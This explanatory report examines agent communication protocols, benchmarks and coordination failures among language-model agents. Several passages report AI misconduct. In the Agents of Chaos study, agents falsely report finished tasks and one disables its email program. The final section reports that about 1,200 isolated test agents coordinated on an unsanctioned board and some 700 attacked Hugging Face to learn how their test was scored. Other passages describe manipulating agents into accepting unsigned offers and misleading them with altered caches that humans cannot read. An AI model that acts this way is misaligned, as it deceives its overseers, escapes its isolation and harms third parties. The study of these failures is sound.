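An agent can pause a task to ask for authorisation, including a person's approval for a risky step. If it is working for another agent, it can pass the request up the chain. The specification recommends that the approval go directly to the agent that asked for it, because credentials sent back along the chain are visible to every agent on the way unless the sender encrypts them for the one that needs them. With direct approval, however, work can resume without any message to the agents in between, so each of them has to keep monitoring its task.

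The status "completed" means only that the supplier's agent reports having finished the work. A2A does not check whether the supplier delivered actual files or whether they show the right town. It also does not link delivery to payment, so the problem of whether to deliver or pay first remains.

The NLIP and A2A specifications treat security differently. Ecma International's *Security profiles for Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025) makes the profiles mandatory for any product that claims to conform to NLIP, but doesn't specify how to implement them. A2A requires encryption and credential checks, and recommends or allows other protections, such as signed cards. A mandatory profile helps the publisher only if someone tests suppliers' products against it.

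### What the agents still have to settle

An Agent Card is a supplier's description of its own agent. Ghumare notes that other agents read the list of skills to decide where to send work, and compares the examples in it to product copy. A supplier therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and signing the card proves who issued it but not that the description is accurate.

Buyers face a practical difficulty because A2A has no separate message types for asking a price, making an offer and accepting one. All three use the same method and differ only in their text. Suppose the supplier's agent quotes 480 euros and the publisher's agent replies, "That works for us, we just need to confirm the dates." A person might read this as acceptance, conditional acceptance or a promise to reply later. FIPA's library had distinct performatives for proposing and for accepting a proposal. Two firms can put an equivalent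 label in the structured part of an A2A message, but they would again have to arrange the format between themselves.

Under the specification, the receiving agent may use the message identifier to detect duplicates but doesn't have to, so an order sent twice can be treated as two orders. If the connection breaks just after the publisher's agent sends its order, the agent therefore can't tell whether it is safe to send the order again.

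A2A also leaves the rules of bargaining to the agents. It doesn't stop a supplier from withdrawing an offer while the buyer is accepting it, or a buyer from showing one supplier's quote to another. The publisher's agent can run a Contract Net auction over A2A by sending the same request to four suppliers and comparing the replies, but the deadline and the rule for choosing a winner exist only in its own program. For a second-price auction, the suppliers would also have to know the rule and trust the publisher to follow it.

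A2A also sets no limit on how long a conversation may last. A task can wait for input indefinitely, and each answer can lead to another question. At the speed assumed earlier, about two seconds a message, two agents that keep asking each other for clarification would exchange about 1,800 messages in an hour. The specification recommends limiting how often clients send requests, which would slow such a conversation without ending it.

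### Agreeing on a weaker format

Protocols often let the two sides choose between versions or formats so that newer software can work with older software. In network security, a downgrade attack exploits this choice. In 2014, researchers at Google showed that an attacker who kept interrupting a browser's attempts to connect could make it fall back to an encryption standard from 1996, even though both computers supported a better one. The attacker could then partly break the encryption.

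A2A lets agents fall back at several points. The specification recommends that a client try another connection method if the preferred one fails, and an agent must treat a request without a version number as version 0.3. The specification advises clients that need the latest features to avoid automatic fallback because they might lose functions without noticing. An older version is not necessarily less secure.

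Optional additions to the protocol, called extensions, are a clearer case. Suppose a trade association defines an extension for signed offers, and the publisher's agent asks to use it. If the supplier's agent does not support the requested version, it should reject the request only if its own card marks the extension as required. Otherwise it should ignore the extension and carry on, and the publisher's agent has to notice that the offer it receives is unsigned. A supplier that does not want to be held to its quotes can leave the extension out deliberately, so this can happen without an outside attacker.

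Agents that negotiate a format in conversation can also be talked into an unsafe one. A supplier's agent might claim that signed messages are causing errors and suggest plain text "just for this order", and a language model trying to complete the purchase may accept. Agora's hash would not prevent this mistake, because it proves only that both sides have the same routine, not that the routine is safe.

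The publisher can reduce the risk by setting a minimum requirement in ordinary code that its agent cannot change, such as never accepting an unsigned offer above 200 euros. But if only two of the four suppliers can sign, the publisher gets only two usable quotes, and the cheapest may not be among them. The two sides can also sign a record of the options each offered, as current web encryption does. This exposes tampering by a third party but doesn't help when the other side prefers the weaker option.

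### Whether the protocol should do more

The argument for a thin protocol is old in network design. In 1984 Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark argued that a network should not try to provide functions that only the programs at its ends can carry out completely. Their main example is sending a file. Even if the network delivers every piece correctly, the file can be damaged while one of the two computers reads or stores it, so the programs at the ends have to check it anyway. Similarly, only the publisher can check that the photographs suit its map. A single set of bargaining rules would also suit few trades, because an offer for photographs might stand for a week and an offer for shares for a fraction of a second.

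FIPA's experience partly supports this view. FIPA tried to define what every message meant, and the result was hard to use and impossible to check. A2A standardised less and attracted support from many large companies within about a year. Its simpler design isn't the only reason, because language models also made it far more useful than an agent language was in 2002. Sander and colleagues expect several protocols to work together in layers, rather than one protocol to do everything. Payment mandates, for example, can be added as a separate layer.

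This plan works only if both sides use the same higher layer. If each of the publisher's four suppliers has a different format for binding offers, the publisher again needs four custom links, even though all five agents use A2A. Companies may also never add what the basic protocol leaves optional, since a supplier gains little from making its own promises easier to enforce.

The gaps call for different solutions. Almost every purchase needs a way to mark a message as a binding offer, give it an expiry time, sign it and recognise a duplicate. These features don't depend on what is for sale or how the price is set, so there is a good case for one common extension that buyers can insist on. Auction rules and quality checks vary much more and seem better left to particular markets. Limits on when to stop need no common standard, because the publisher can cap its own agent's messages and spending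 without any supplier's agreement.

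## Measuring delay and the cost of checking messages, 2025 to 2026

A message between two agents takes about 8 ms with NLIP and 66 ms with the official A2A software kit when no language model runs. Sinha and colleagues measured these times with a chain of three agents. The first receives the transcript of a spoken question, the second uses a language model to choose forums on the discussion site Reddit, and the third searches those forums. The last hop involves no model, so its duration shows how much delay the protocol itself adds.

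The team used three Apple computers of different ages and ran every query five times. On the first computer, the averages were:

| | NLIP | A2A kit | Python-A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hop, without a model | 8 ms | 66 ms | 32 ms |
| Whole chain, with a model | 778 ms | 859 ms | 781 ms |

Most of the gap on the last hop comes from setting up the connection. On the oldest computer, this took 62.7 ms with the A2A kit and 2.6 ms with NLIP, while sending the message took about 5 ms with either. The A2A kit seems to fetch the other agent's Agent Card and start new client software for every request. On the newest computer, the kit's set-up time fell to 25.9 ms, which reduced NLIP's lead from almost tenfold to about fourfold.

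Keeping the connection open between requests cut the A2A kit's set-up time to less than 1 ms. On the oldest computer, however, sending time rose from 5 ms to 18 ms, for reasons the researchers could not explain, and the whole hop took 20 ms, compared with 7 ms for NLIP. On the newest, the hop took 9.6 ms, compared with 7.6 ms for NLIP, and in a larger run with 200 queries the A2A kit was slightly faster than NLIP on one of the two hops. Python-A2A, a separate implementation of the same protocol, was also about twice as fast as the official kit on the two older computers. The original gap is therefore probably due more to the kit's code than to A2A's message design.

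The comparison may also make NLIP look better than it is. Sinha and colleagues did not measure how much overhead login checks equal to A2A's would add to NLIP. They work for IBM and Red Hat, two of the companies behind NLIP, although they did publish the results in which A2A caught up.

For the map publisher, a difference of 58 ms on each of five hops adds up to 0.29 s. That is about 3% of the ten-second purchase with language models, but it would double the time taken by the quarter-second purchase without them.

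### Many requests at once

Sinha and colleagues sent one request at a time. Du, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ProtocolBench*, found much larger differences between protocols when many requests had to share a few agents. They compared A2A, ACP, ANP and Agora in four scenarios, with the same model, prompts and tasks for each protocol:

| Scenario | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Document questions | A planner directs a small team | A2A completed 9.3 tasks on average, the others 5.3 to 7.3 |
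| Queue | A coordinator hands 1,000 requests to four workers | Mean delay from 9.66 s (ACP) to 13.14 s (Agora) |
| Failures | Every 120 s, three of eight agents stop and later rejoin | Recovery in about 8 s with every protocol |
| Security | Two model "doctors" answer medical questions during simulated attacks | ANP and Agora had all five protections tested, A2A and ACP three |

In the queue test, the difference in delay between ACP and A2A was not statistically significant. Encoding and decoding messages explains almost none of the 3.5 s difference between ACP and Agora, because it took Agora only 4 ms per message with four agents. ACP's requests took between 6.9 and 14.2 s, while ANP's took between 0.2 and 50.1 s, which suggests that some ANP requests waited a long time in the queue.

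Small delays add up when requests wait in line. If a worker needs an extra 0.2 s for each request, the tenth request in line finishes 2 s later. A test with one request at a time doesn't measure this buildup, so the choice of protocol may still matter for a busy supplier despite the near parity in Sinha and colleagues' chain.

In the failure test, the 8 seconds of recovery began when the agents stopped and included a 2-second restart delay. The protocols differed more in how well they worked after recovery. Before the failures, the agents found answers to about 15% of the queries with each protocol. Afterwards, A2A kept 98.9% of that rate, ACP 92.4%, ANP 87.0% and Agora 81.3%. Du and colleagues treat these figures as a rough sign that messages were getting through again, not as a measure of correct answers.

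They attribute A2A's result to its self-contained requests, which can be sent again to an agent that has restarted. This is harmless for a search, but resending an order after a crash could buy the photographs twice.

Du and colleagues also built a router that chooses a protocol for each part of a system, and report that it cut recovery time from 8.00 to 6.55 s. But 8.00 s was A2A's time, and the router also chose A2A in that test, so the choice of protocol can't explain the improvement.

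### A bridge between two protocols

If a supplier's agent uses ANP and the publisher's agent uses A2A, a program called a bridge can connect them by translating between the two formats. In Du and colleagues' test on a single computer, the bridge added 0.8 ms per message, so translating a thousand messages would add less than a second.

The bridge cannot pass on security guarantees that one side lacks. ANP can encrypt a message from sender to receiver, but a bridge has to read the message to translate it, so the encryption ends at the bridge. The supplier's proof of identity does not carry over the bridge either if the publisher's agent cannot check ANP's identifiers. The publisher then has to trust whoever runs the bridge not to change an offer of 450 euros to 480.

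A signed offer could still be verified after passing through the bridge if the bridge left it unchanged and the publisher's agent could check the signature. The two companies would have to agree on the signed format separately, which would make the bridge less convenient.

### What each check costs

A signature is the check that adds the least overhead. An ordinary processor can make or verify one with Ed25519, a common method, in well under a millisecond, and the signature adds 64 bytes to the message. Both amounts are too small to matter in either version of the purchase.

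Keeping a log adds slightly more delay. Writing a message to a solid-state disk before acting on it usually takes no more than a few milliseconds. Each entry can include a hash of the one before it, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. The publisher could still rewrite the whole log, so a supplier may want a third party to hold a copy. If the agents wait for the third party's receipt, each message takes another round trip. At 50 ms per round trip, that adds 0.25 s to a five-message purchase. The agents can send the copies in the background instead, but a crash may then destroy the latest entries, which an investigator would most want to read.

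A review by a second language model takes about as long as the first model's work. At the earlier figure of 2 s of model time per message, reviewing only the acceptance lengthens the purchase from 10.3 to 12.3 s. Reviewing all five messages lengthens it to 20.3 s and doubles the computing cost.

The reviewer also makes mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 orders are wrong, and the reviewer stops 90% of the wrong orders and 5% of the right ones. It then stops 18 wrong orders and 49 right ones, and an employee has to tell them apart. The reviewer's success rate may also be lower than it seems if it is a copy of the first model, since both may misread the same offer in the same way.

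### Agreement when some machines lie

Consensus needs the most machines and messages. It is useful when several companies keep a shared record and none trusts another to run it alone. For instance, companies that keep a shared record of the publisher's spending have to agree on which of two orders came first.

Some machines may crash, and others may send conflicting messages to different partners. In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease compared this problem to Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. Agreement despite such faults is called Byzantine agreement. If there is no fixed limit on how long messages take, tolerating f faulty machines requires at least 3f + 1 machines in total.

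If f of n machines may never answer, the others must be able to decide after n − f votes. Suppose one group of n − f machines votes that order A came first and another votes for order B. The two groups have at least n − 2f machines in common, and up to f of these may be faulty and have voted both ways. A correct machine votes only once, so the two groups cannot both exist if at least one of the shared machines is correct. To guarantee this, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must be greater than 3f.

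If one of four machines sends false messages, any two groups of three share at least two machines, so they share at least one that works correctly. Two groups of two drawn from only three machines might share only the faulty one.

Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published a widely used method in 1999, called Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, or PBFT. In a normal round, one machine acts as leader:

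1. The leader sends its proposal to the n − 1 others.
2. Each of the others tells every other machine which proposal it received, which takes (n − 1)² messages.
3. Once a machine has seen enough matching messages, it tells all the others that it is ready to commit. If all n do so, this takes n(n − 1) messages.

The total is 2n(n − 1), without the client's request and the replies to it:

| Machines | Liars tolerated | Messages |
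|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 24 |
| 7 | 2 | 84 |
| 10 | 3 | 180 |
| 100 | 33 | 19,800 |

As in the Contract Net, the delay grows much more slowly than the number of messages. If a message takes 25 ms to arrive, the three steps take about 75 ms. Four machines can therefore agree far sooner than a second model can review an offer, unless the leader fails and the others have to replace it first.

PBFT makes the machines agree on a statement but doesn't check whether it is true. If a supplier's agent lies about the age of its photographs, all four machines will record the same false statement. The companies could have a language model on each machine inspect the photographs before voting, but PBFT tolerates only one faulty machine in a group of four, and four copies of one model may all misjudge the same photograph. Letting language models argue until they agree gives even less assurance, because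 a conversation doesn't enforce PBFT's voting rules.

### Ruling out deadlock in advance

Developers can remove some faults, such as deadlocks, before the agents exchange any messages. In a deadlock, each agent waits for another, so none can proceed. If the publisher's agent waits for the photographs before paying and the supplier's agent waits for the payment before delivering, both can wait forever. Tests may miss a deadlock that occurs only when messages arrive in an unusual order.

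In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) developed a language in which a programmer describes the agents' whole exchange once. The language builds on the message sequence chart, a standard diagram with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. Software then derives a separate program for each agent from that description, a step called projection.

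Their main example can be adapted to the photograph purchase. The publisher's buying agent decides whether an offer needs review. If it does, the agent sends the offer to an employee, who sends a comment to the publisher's accounts agent. In either case, the buying agent places the order, and the supplier's agent sends an invoice to the accounts agent. The accounts agent must read any comment before processing the invoice.

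The invoice may arrive first, because the employee is slower than the supplier's agent. An accounts agent that handles messages as they arrive would then take the invoice without knowing whether to expect a comment. Projection solves this by making the buying agent announce its decision to everyone whose next steps depend on it:

| Step | Buying agent | Employee | Supplier's agent | Accounts agent |
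|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review needed: yes or no | announces | receives | | receives |
| If yes: offer | sends | receives | | |
| If yes: comment | | sends | | receives |
| Order | sends | | receives | |
| Invoice | | | sends | receives |

Each column is one participant's program. The announcements add two messages here. In a loop, the agent in charge has to announce before every repetition whether to continue, since the others can't otherwise know.

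Bollig and colleagues proved that any partly finished exchange between the projected programs can be completed, and checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The programs also preserve the order of steps. If the workflow places an employee's approval before a payment, the agent that pays must wait for the approval. The review in the example doesn't slow down the supplier, which works at the same time. Only the accounts agent waits for both.

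The proof does not cover the content of the models' answers. It also assumes that every loop eventually ends and that every call to a model returns, so an agent can still wait forever for a model that has stalled. Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. They also assume that channels deliver messages in the order sent, which Chopra and colleagues do not assume. The guarantee holds only if every agent runs its projected program, which the publisher can arrange for its own agents but not for a supplier's.

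A small experiment shows that well-coordinated agents can still produce a wrong answer. Researchers asked language models to write workflows that divided the calculation (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − x) among three calculator agents. The whole result was to be 0 if x was 3, since that would mean dividing by zero. GPT-4.1's workflows passed the software's checks in all ten runs, but only six gave the right result. In the other four, the agents completed their exchange without a deadlock but returned −10, because the workflow applied the rule for zero only to the division.

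GPT-4.1 mini needed about four attempts per run and then got nine of ten right, while three weaker models never produced an acceptable workflow. All the models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models would probably make fewer such errors, but the software still could not detect the remaining ones.

### Passing internal states in place of text

Since language models account for most of the delay, some researchers have tried to let agents communicate without written messages. In latent communication, one agent passes its model's internal state to another. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 representative works, half of which transmit the key-value cache.

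A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each of the model's layers computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that the model uses to process later tokens. The model caches these to avoid recomputing them. When two agents exchange text, the sender's model writes the message one token at a time, and the receiver's model computes keys and values for it again. If both agents run the same model, the sender can send its cache instead. The receiver puts it in front of its own cache and continues as if it had already read the text that the sender's cache covers.

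Zou, Qiu and colleagues also replaced the agents' written reasoning in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). In their system, LatentMAS, the model applies a fixed conversion to the output of its last layer and uses the result as its next input, for up to 80 steps. The agent then passes on its cache, and only the last agent in the chain writes text. LatentMAS produced 71 to 84% fewer output tokens than agents that exchanged text and ran 4 to 4.3 times as fast.

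Agents that run different models need an adapter to translate the cache. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) built a 13-megabyte adapter, compared with 956 megabytes for an earlier system. In early experiments, agents using it communicated 8.5 times as fast as with text.

Liu warns against comparing such figures across papers, because hardware, text lengths and definitions of delay differ. Passing a cache saves time only if

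time saved > set-up + S/B + alignment + insertion

Here S is the size of the cache and B the speed of the connection. Alignment is the time needed to adapt the cache to the receiver's model, and insertion is the time needed to load it. For a model with 36 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at 2 bytes a number, a cache for 1,000 tokens takes up 147 megabytes, while the text itself takes up about 4 kilobytes. Sending the cache takes 1.2 s at 1 gigabit per second and 12 s at 100 megabits per second. If passing the cache saves 2 s of model time, it is worthwhile only on the faster connection. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes sending a single layer, which would reduce the cache in this example to about 4 megabytes.

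Supporters of the method also report more accurate answers, which they attribute to the richer information in the cache. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the receiver the cache from a different question. On standard mathematics and science tests, which the receiver could solve alone, scores with the wrong cache were within 2.8 percentage points of scores with the right one. LatentMAS had claimed an average gain of the same size. On medical questions, filling the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but using another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4, so the receiver needed a normal-looking cache but apparently not the one from the question it was answering.

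The cache's content mattered when only the sender had the necessary facts. In one test, the sender read four made-up pairs of words and the receiver had to pick the partner of one word from four choices. An 8-billion-parameter model answered every question correctly with the cache from those pairs, but only 23 to 25% with a cache from four irrelevant pairs, about the same as guessing.

In a smaller study, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) found more mixed results. On hard mathematics problems, passing the cache raised a small model's score by 15 points, but 8.3 of those points remained when the cache came from a different problem, so more than half the gain did not depend on relevant content. The content would matter in a purchase, because the buyer and seller each know things the other doesn't. But if all the agents have the same information, designers should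 first check whether they need the second agent.

Passing a cache instead of text also removes the record that people could read. When two agents exchange text, an employee can look up what the supplier's agent offered. A cache holds millions of numbers, and nobody can read a price directly from them. The supplier can sign the cache, but the signature would prove only which numbers the supplier sent.

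A false cache can also mislead the receiver. When Cheng and colleagues supplied the cache from a different set of word pairs, about 64% of the answers matched the wrong set. Liu cites evidence that checking only the visible text can miss an altered cache, while checking the cache itself can detect the change. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a fragile watermark for this purpose, a hidden pattern that alterations should damage. Such checks don't help against a supplier that deliberately sends a misleading cache.

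Liu suggests sending a short readable commitment with the cache and binding the two together. A signature over both can show that they belong to the same message, but not that their contents agree. The text might offer the photographs for 450 euros while the cache makes the publisher's model more likely to accept a higher price later. The publisher would therefore do better to accept only text from suppliers. It could still use caches among its own agents to save time, but if one of them placed a bad order, the publisher would have no written exchange to show which agent had made the mistake.

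## Coordination failures between language-model agents, 2025 to 2026

Teams of language-model agents often fail even when every message arrives and no program crashes. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces, which are logs of a team's messages and actions, from seven multi-agent frameworks. Human experts read 150 traces closely and sorted the failures into 14 kinds in three groups. A language model then labelled the full collection.

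| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | repeating finished steps, not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | not asking for clarification, drifting off the task |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | stopping too early, checking too little |

These are shares of the failures, so they do not measure how often teams fail. Reporting them with decimals also overstates how certain the labels are. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for teams of agents, found that failed runs often end with a plausible but unusable answer and no error signal. Language models that judged the same runs also disagreed about what had gone wrong.

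A developer can use the three groups to decide where to look for a remedy, but can learn little from them about the effect of speed, because a team can check its work badly at any pace. Tracing how each kind of failure develops makes that effect clearer.

### Misread handoffs

In a handoff, one agent passes a task to another, usually with a short description. An agent working alone keeps the history of its work in one text, but a team has to compress that history into messages, so the receiver doesn't receive any details the sender left out.

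In one trace from Cemri and colleagues, a supervising agent told a second agent to log in to a phone service with an email address. The second agent read the service's documentation, which required a phone number. It used the email address anyway, without telling the supervisor or asking for the number, so the login failed. Failing to ask for clarification made up 6.8% of all labelled failures.

The map publisher could have the same problem if its orchestrator asked another agent to order photographs of Newport, since several towns have that name. Asking which Newport and getting an answer would add two messages, or about four seconds at the illustrative speed used earlier. Without that exchange, the supplier might send an aircraft to the wrong town.

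Speed makes a misreading harder to catch, because the receiving agent may place the order before anyone reads the message. It does not cause the misreading, since the words would be just as ambiguous if the agent took an hour to answer.

### Deadlock between agents that act at once

Agents can also block one another even when each has understood its task perfectly. Suppose two of the publisher's agents are planning separate survey flights. Each flight needs an aircraft and a camera, but only one aircraft and one camera are available. If one agent books the aircraft, the other books the camera, and neither releases its booking, neither flight can take place.

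In the standard version of this problem, which Edsger Dijkstra described in 1965, five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, every fork is taken and nobody can eat.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, set this problem to language models. Five copies of one model played the philosophers for up to 30 steps. At each step, an agent saw only its own two forks and chose to take the left one, take the right one, put down what it held, or wait. The researchers ran 20 or 30 episodes per setting and compared the models with a program that chose at random:

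| Model | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when they act in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |

Random choice did well because agents choosing at random rarely all chose the same side, whereas copies of one model with nearly the same instructions tend to make the same choice. But there were so few episodes that the difference between GPT-5.2 and random choice could be due to chance.

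Under the test's strict definition, an episode counted as a deadlock as soon as every fork was taken and no agent held two, even though the agents could still have put their forks down. Choosing at random led to the fewest deadlocks but produced only 0.30 meals per step, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2 and 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.5.

Acting in turn solved the problem for most models because each agent could see what the one before it had done. Claude Opus 4.5 failed for a different reason. In the deadlocked episodes, its agents chose to wait about 36% of the time and kept holding their forks, so time ran out.

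Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks, and changed the rules around it. In some settings the agents could send messages to the whole table before acting. In others, they got an extra paragraph of instructions and no messages:

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
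| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Instruction to think about what others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to vary the timing | 0% | 0.28 |
| Fixed order for taking forks | 0% | 0.73 |

A single round of messages hardly helped. If five agents all announce that they will take the left fork, each learns that there is a conflict but not who will give way. Further rounds let them settle on different roles. Even then, the agents did what they had announced only 76% of the time.

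The fixed order worked best and needed no messages. Even-numbered agents took the right fork first, and odd-numbered agents took the left. Most neighbours therefore reached for the same fork first, and the one that missed it held no fork that another agent needed. The publisher could similarly require every agent to book the aircraft before the camera.

Doubling the group to ten agents reduced deadlocks from 90% to 10%. Part of this drop may come from how deadlock is defined, since all ten forks are less likely to be taken at once than all five. But the larger group also ate far more, at 1.11 meals per step, so it really was less blocked.

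Agents that take an hour over each decision can deadlock as easily as fast ones if they all commit before learning what the others are doing. The order of events causes the deadlock, so speeding up decisions and messages equally would not prevent it. Speed matters when agents are racing and skip the messages to save time. If each model call takes two seconds, three rounds of messages lengthen each step from two seconds to eight. A fixed order avoids this delay, as do the deadlock-free workflows that Bollig and colleagues derive in advance.

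### Endless loops

Agents in a loop keep working without making progress. Repeating finished steps was the most common single failure in Cemri and colleagues' traces, at 15.7%, and failing to recognise when to stop accounted for another 12.4%. Unless the developer adds a stopping rule, a conversation between two models ends only when one of them judges it finished.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied how agents behave when they keep running beyond a short test. They set up six agents on two Discord servers, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer, an email account and a memory it could edit, and it could run any command. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers gave the agents ordinary requests and also tried to make them fail.

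People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to work independently. The software could wake an agent every 30 minutes to look for work, but this timer often failed. Yet one exchange between agents ran for at least nine days.

Speed did not cause that loop, but faster messages make a loop more expensive. Over nine days, a loop produces 432 messages at a rate of one every 30 minutes, and 388,800 at one every two seconds. At an illustrative price of one cent per message, the slow loop costs about 4 euros and the fast one almost 3,900 euros.

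A limit of 50 messages would stop the fast loop after 100 seconds and the slow one after 25 hours, and each would cost 50 cents. A time limit of one day would stop the slow loop slightly sooner, but the fast one would cost 432 euros. For software billed by use, a limit on messages is therefore safer than a limit on time.

The nine-day exchange shows that such a loop can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and describe their work as exploratory.

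### Errors passed on and enlarged

An agent usually cannot tell when a statement it receives is false, so it builds on the false statement. If each hop in a chain introduces a serious error 2% of the time and nobody corrects it, a message arrives without a serious error 90% of the time after five hops, but only 67% of the time after 20. If a check at every hop catches four out of five errors, the figure for 20 hops rises to 92%.

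False reports of success are especially easy to pass on. In several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its whole email program and did not properly check that the secret was gone. Any other agent that relied on its report would have started from a false assumption.

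When agents work in sequence, their confidence can grow even if the evidence doesn't. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents did this to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the last one gave a confident figure.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a central coordinator limits such errors. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same computing budget. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with one another. In centralised teams, they reported to an orchestrator, and in hybrid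 teams they had an orchestrator but could also talk to one another.

| Set-up | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The figures in the last column estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams left 63.0% of tasks unsolved, 1.18 times the 53.4% for one agent. Centralised teams left 53.7% unsolved, almost the same share as one agent. In the researchers' statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

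The comparison still gives some support to central checking. Agents working alone failed to use information they already had in 16 to 25% of cases, depending on the setting, and a coordinator reduced this to 8%. But the independent teams are a weak baseline, because the program that combined their answers did not compare them or take a vote. Real teams working in parallel would usually do at least one of these.

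How fast an error spreads depends on how the agents are linked. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, propose measuring the time an error takes to reach half the agents. In a chain of 50 agents, an error that starts at one end needs 24 hops to do so, or 48 seconds at two seconds per hop, compared with one hop in a full mesh. Faster hops leave less time to correct an error before another agent acts on it, though they do not make any single agent more likely to repeat it.

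### Agreement without checking

Communication helped agents in the dining philosophers problem because any division of the forks worked as long as every agent accepted it. On questions of fact, however, agents can agree on a wrong answer, even in a fully connected group, which reaches consensus most reliably.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analysed 3,211 discussions that ended in a wrong answer. In 32.8% of them, the agents converged on an answer without verifying it, and in 33.2% they failed to recover from an earlier error. A discussion can have more than one failure label, so the two groups may overlap. Because the collection contains only failures, it cannot show whether discussion does more harm than good.

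A group of agents can lose a correct answer it already had. In one case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, the agents criticised one another's estimates, and the agent with the correct minority view gave it up. In another, a group meant to reach a consensus settled near the middle of its estimates.

Suppose the publisher asks three agents whether a supplier's photographs are recent. Two judge by the supplier's website and say yes, while the third has read the date stored in the files and says no. After they discuss it, all three may say yes, and an employee who sees only the result would take the agreement for strong evidence. The publisher could avoid this by recording each agent's answer and reasons before the discussion starts.

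Speed hardly matters here, because an extra round takes only a few seconds. But it adds no information unless one of the agents checks the files again.

### When one agent does better

Across all of Kim and colleagues' tests, teams performed on average 0.3% worse than a single agent. This average hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) |
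| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents: one can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. In the planning task, which comes from the game Minecraft, each step depends on the one before it. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object. A centralised team had separate agents look up the recipe and check the materials, although any one of them could have done both at once. The team used up its budget on messages.

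Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents usually stops helping once one agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The rule held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set they used to check it. But the statistical term behind it was no longer significant once they allowed for the results coming from only six sets of tasks. Their averages also include exceptions. On office tasks, where one agent already solved 63%, decentralised teams did about 6% better than one agent, although centralised and hybrid teams did slightly worse. On command-line work, where one agent solved only 34%, centralised teams did 19% worse.

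Whether the work can be divided therefore seems a better guide than the success rate alone. The publisher would gain from asking four suppliers at once, but little from having separate agents choose an offer, place the order and pay.

Larger teams also use more of their budget on coordination. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight when building web applications. The two figures measure different things, because low token use does not show that the application works. Kim and colleagues also held the total budget fixed, so each extra agent left the others with less computing time. A company willing to pay more might find larger teams worthwhile.

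### Runaway joint activity

In July 2026, a large group of agents successfully coordinated without authorisation while OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but an independent investigation published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

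The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

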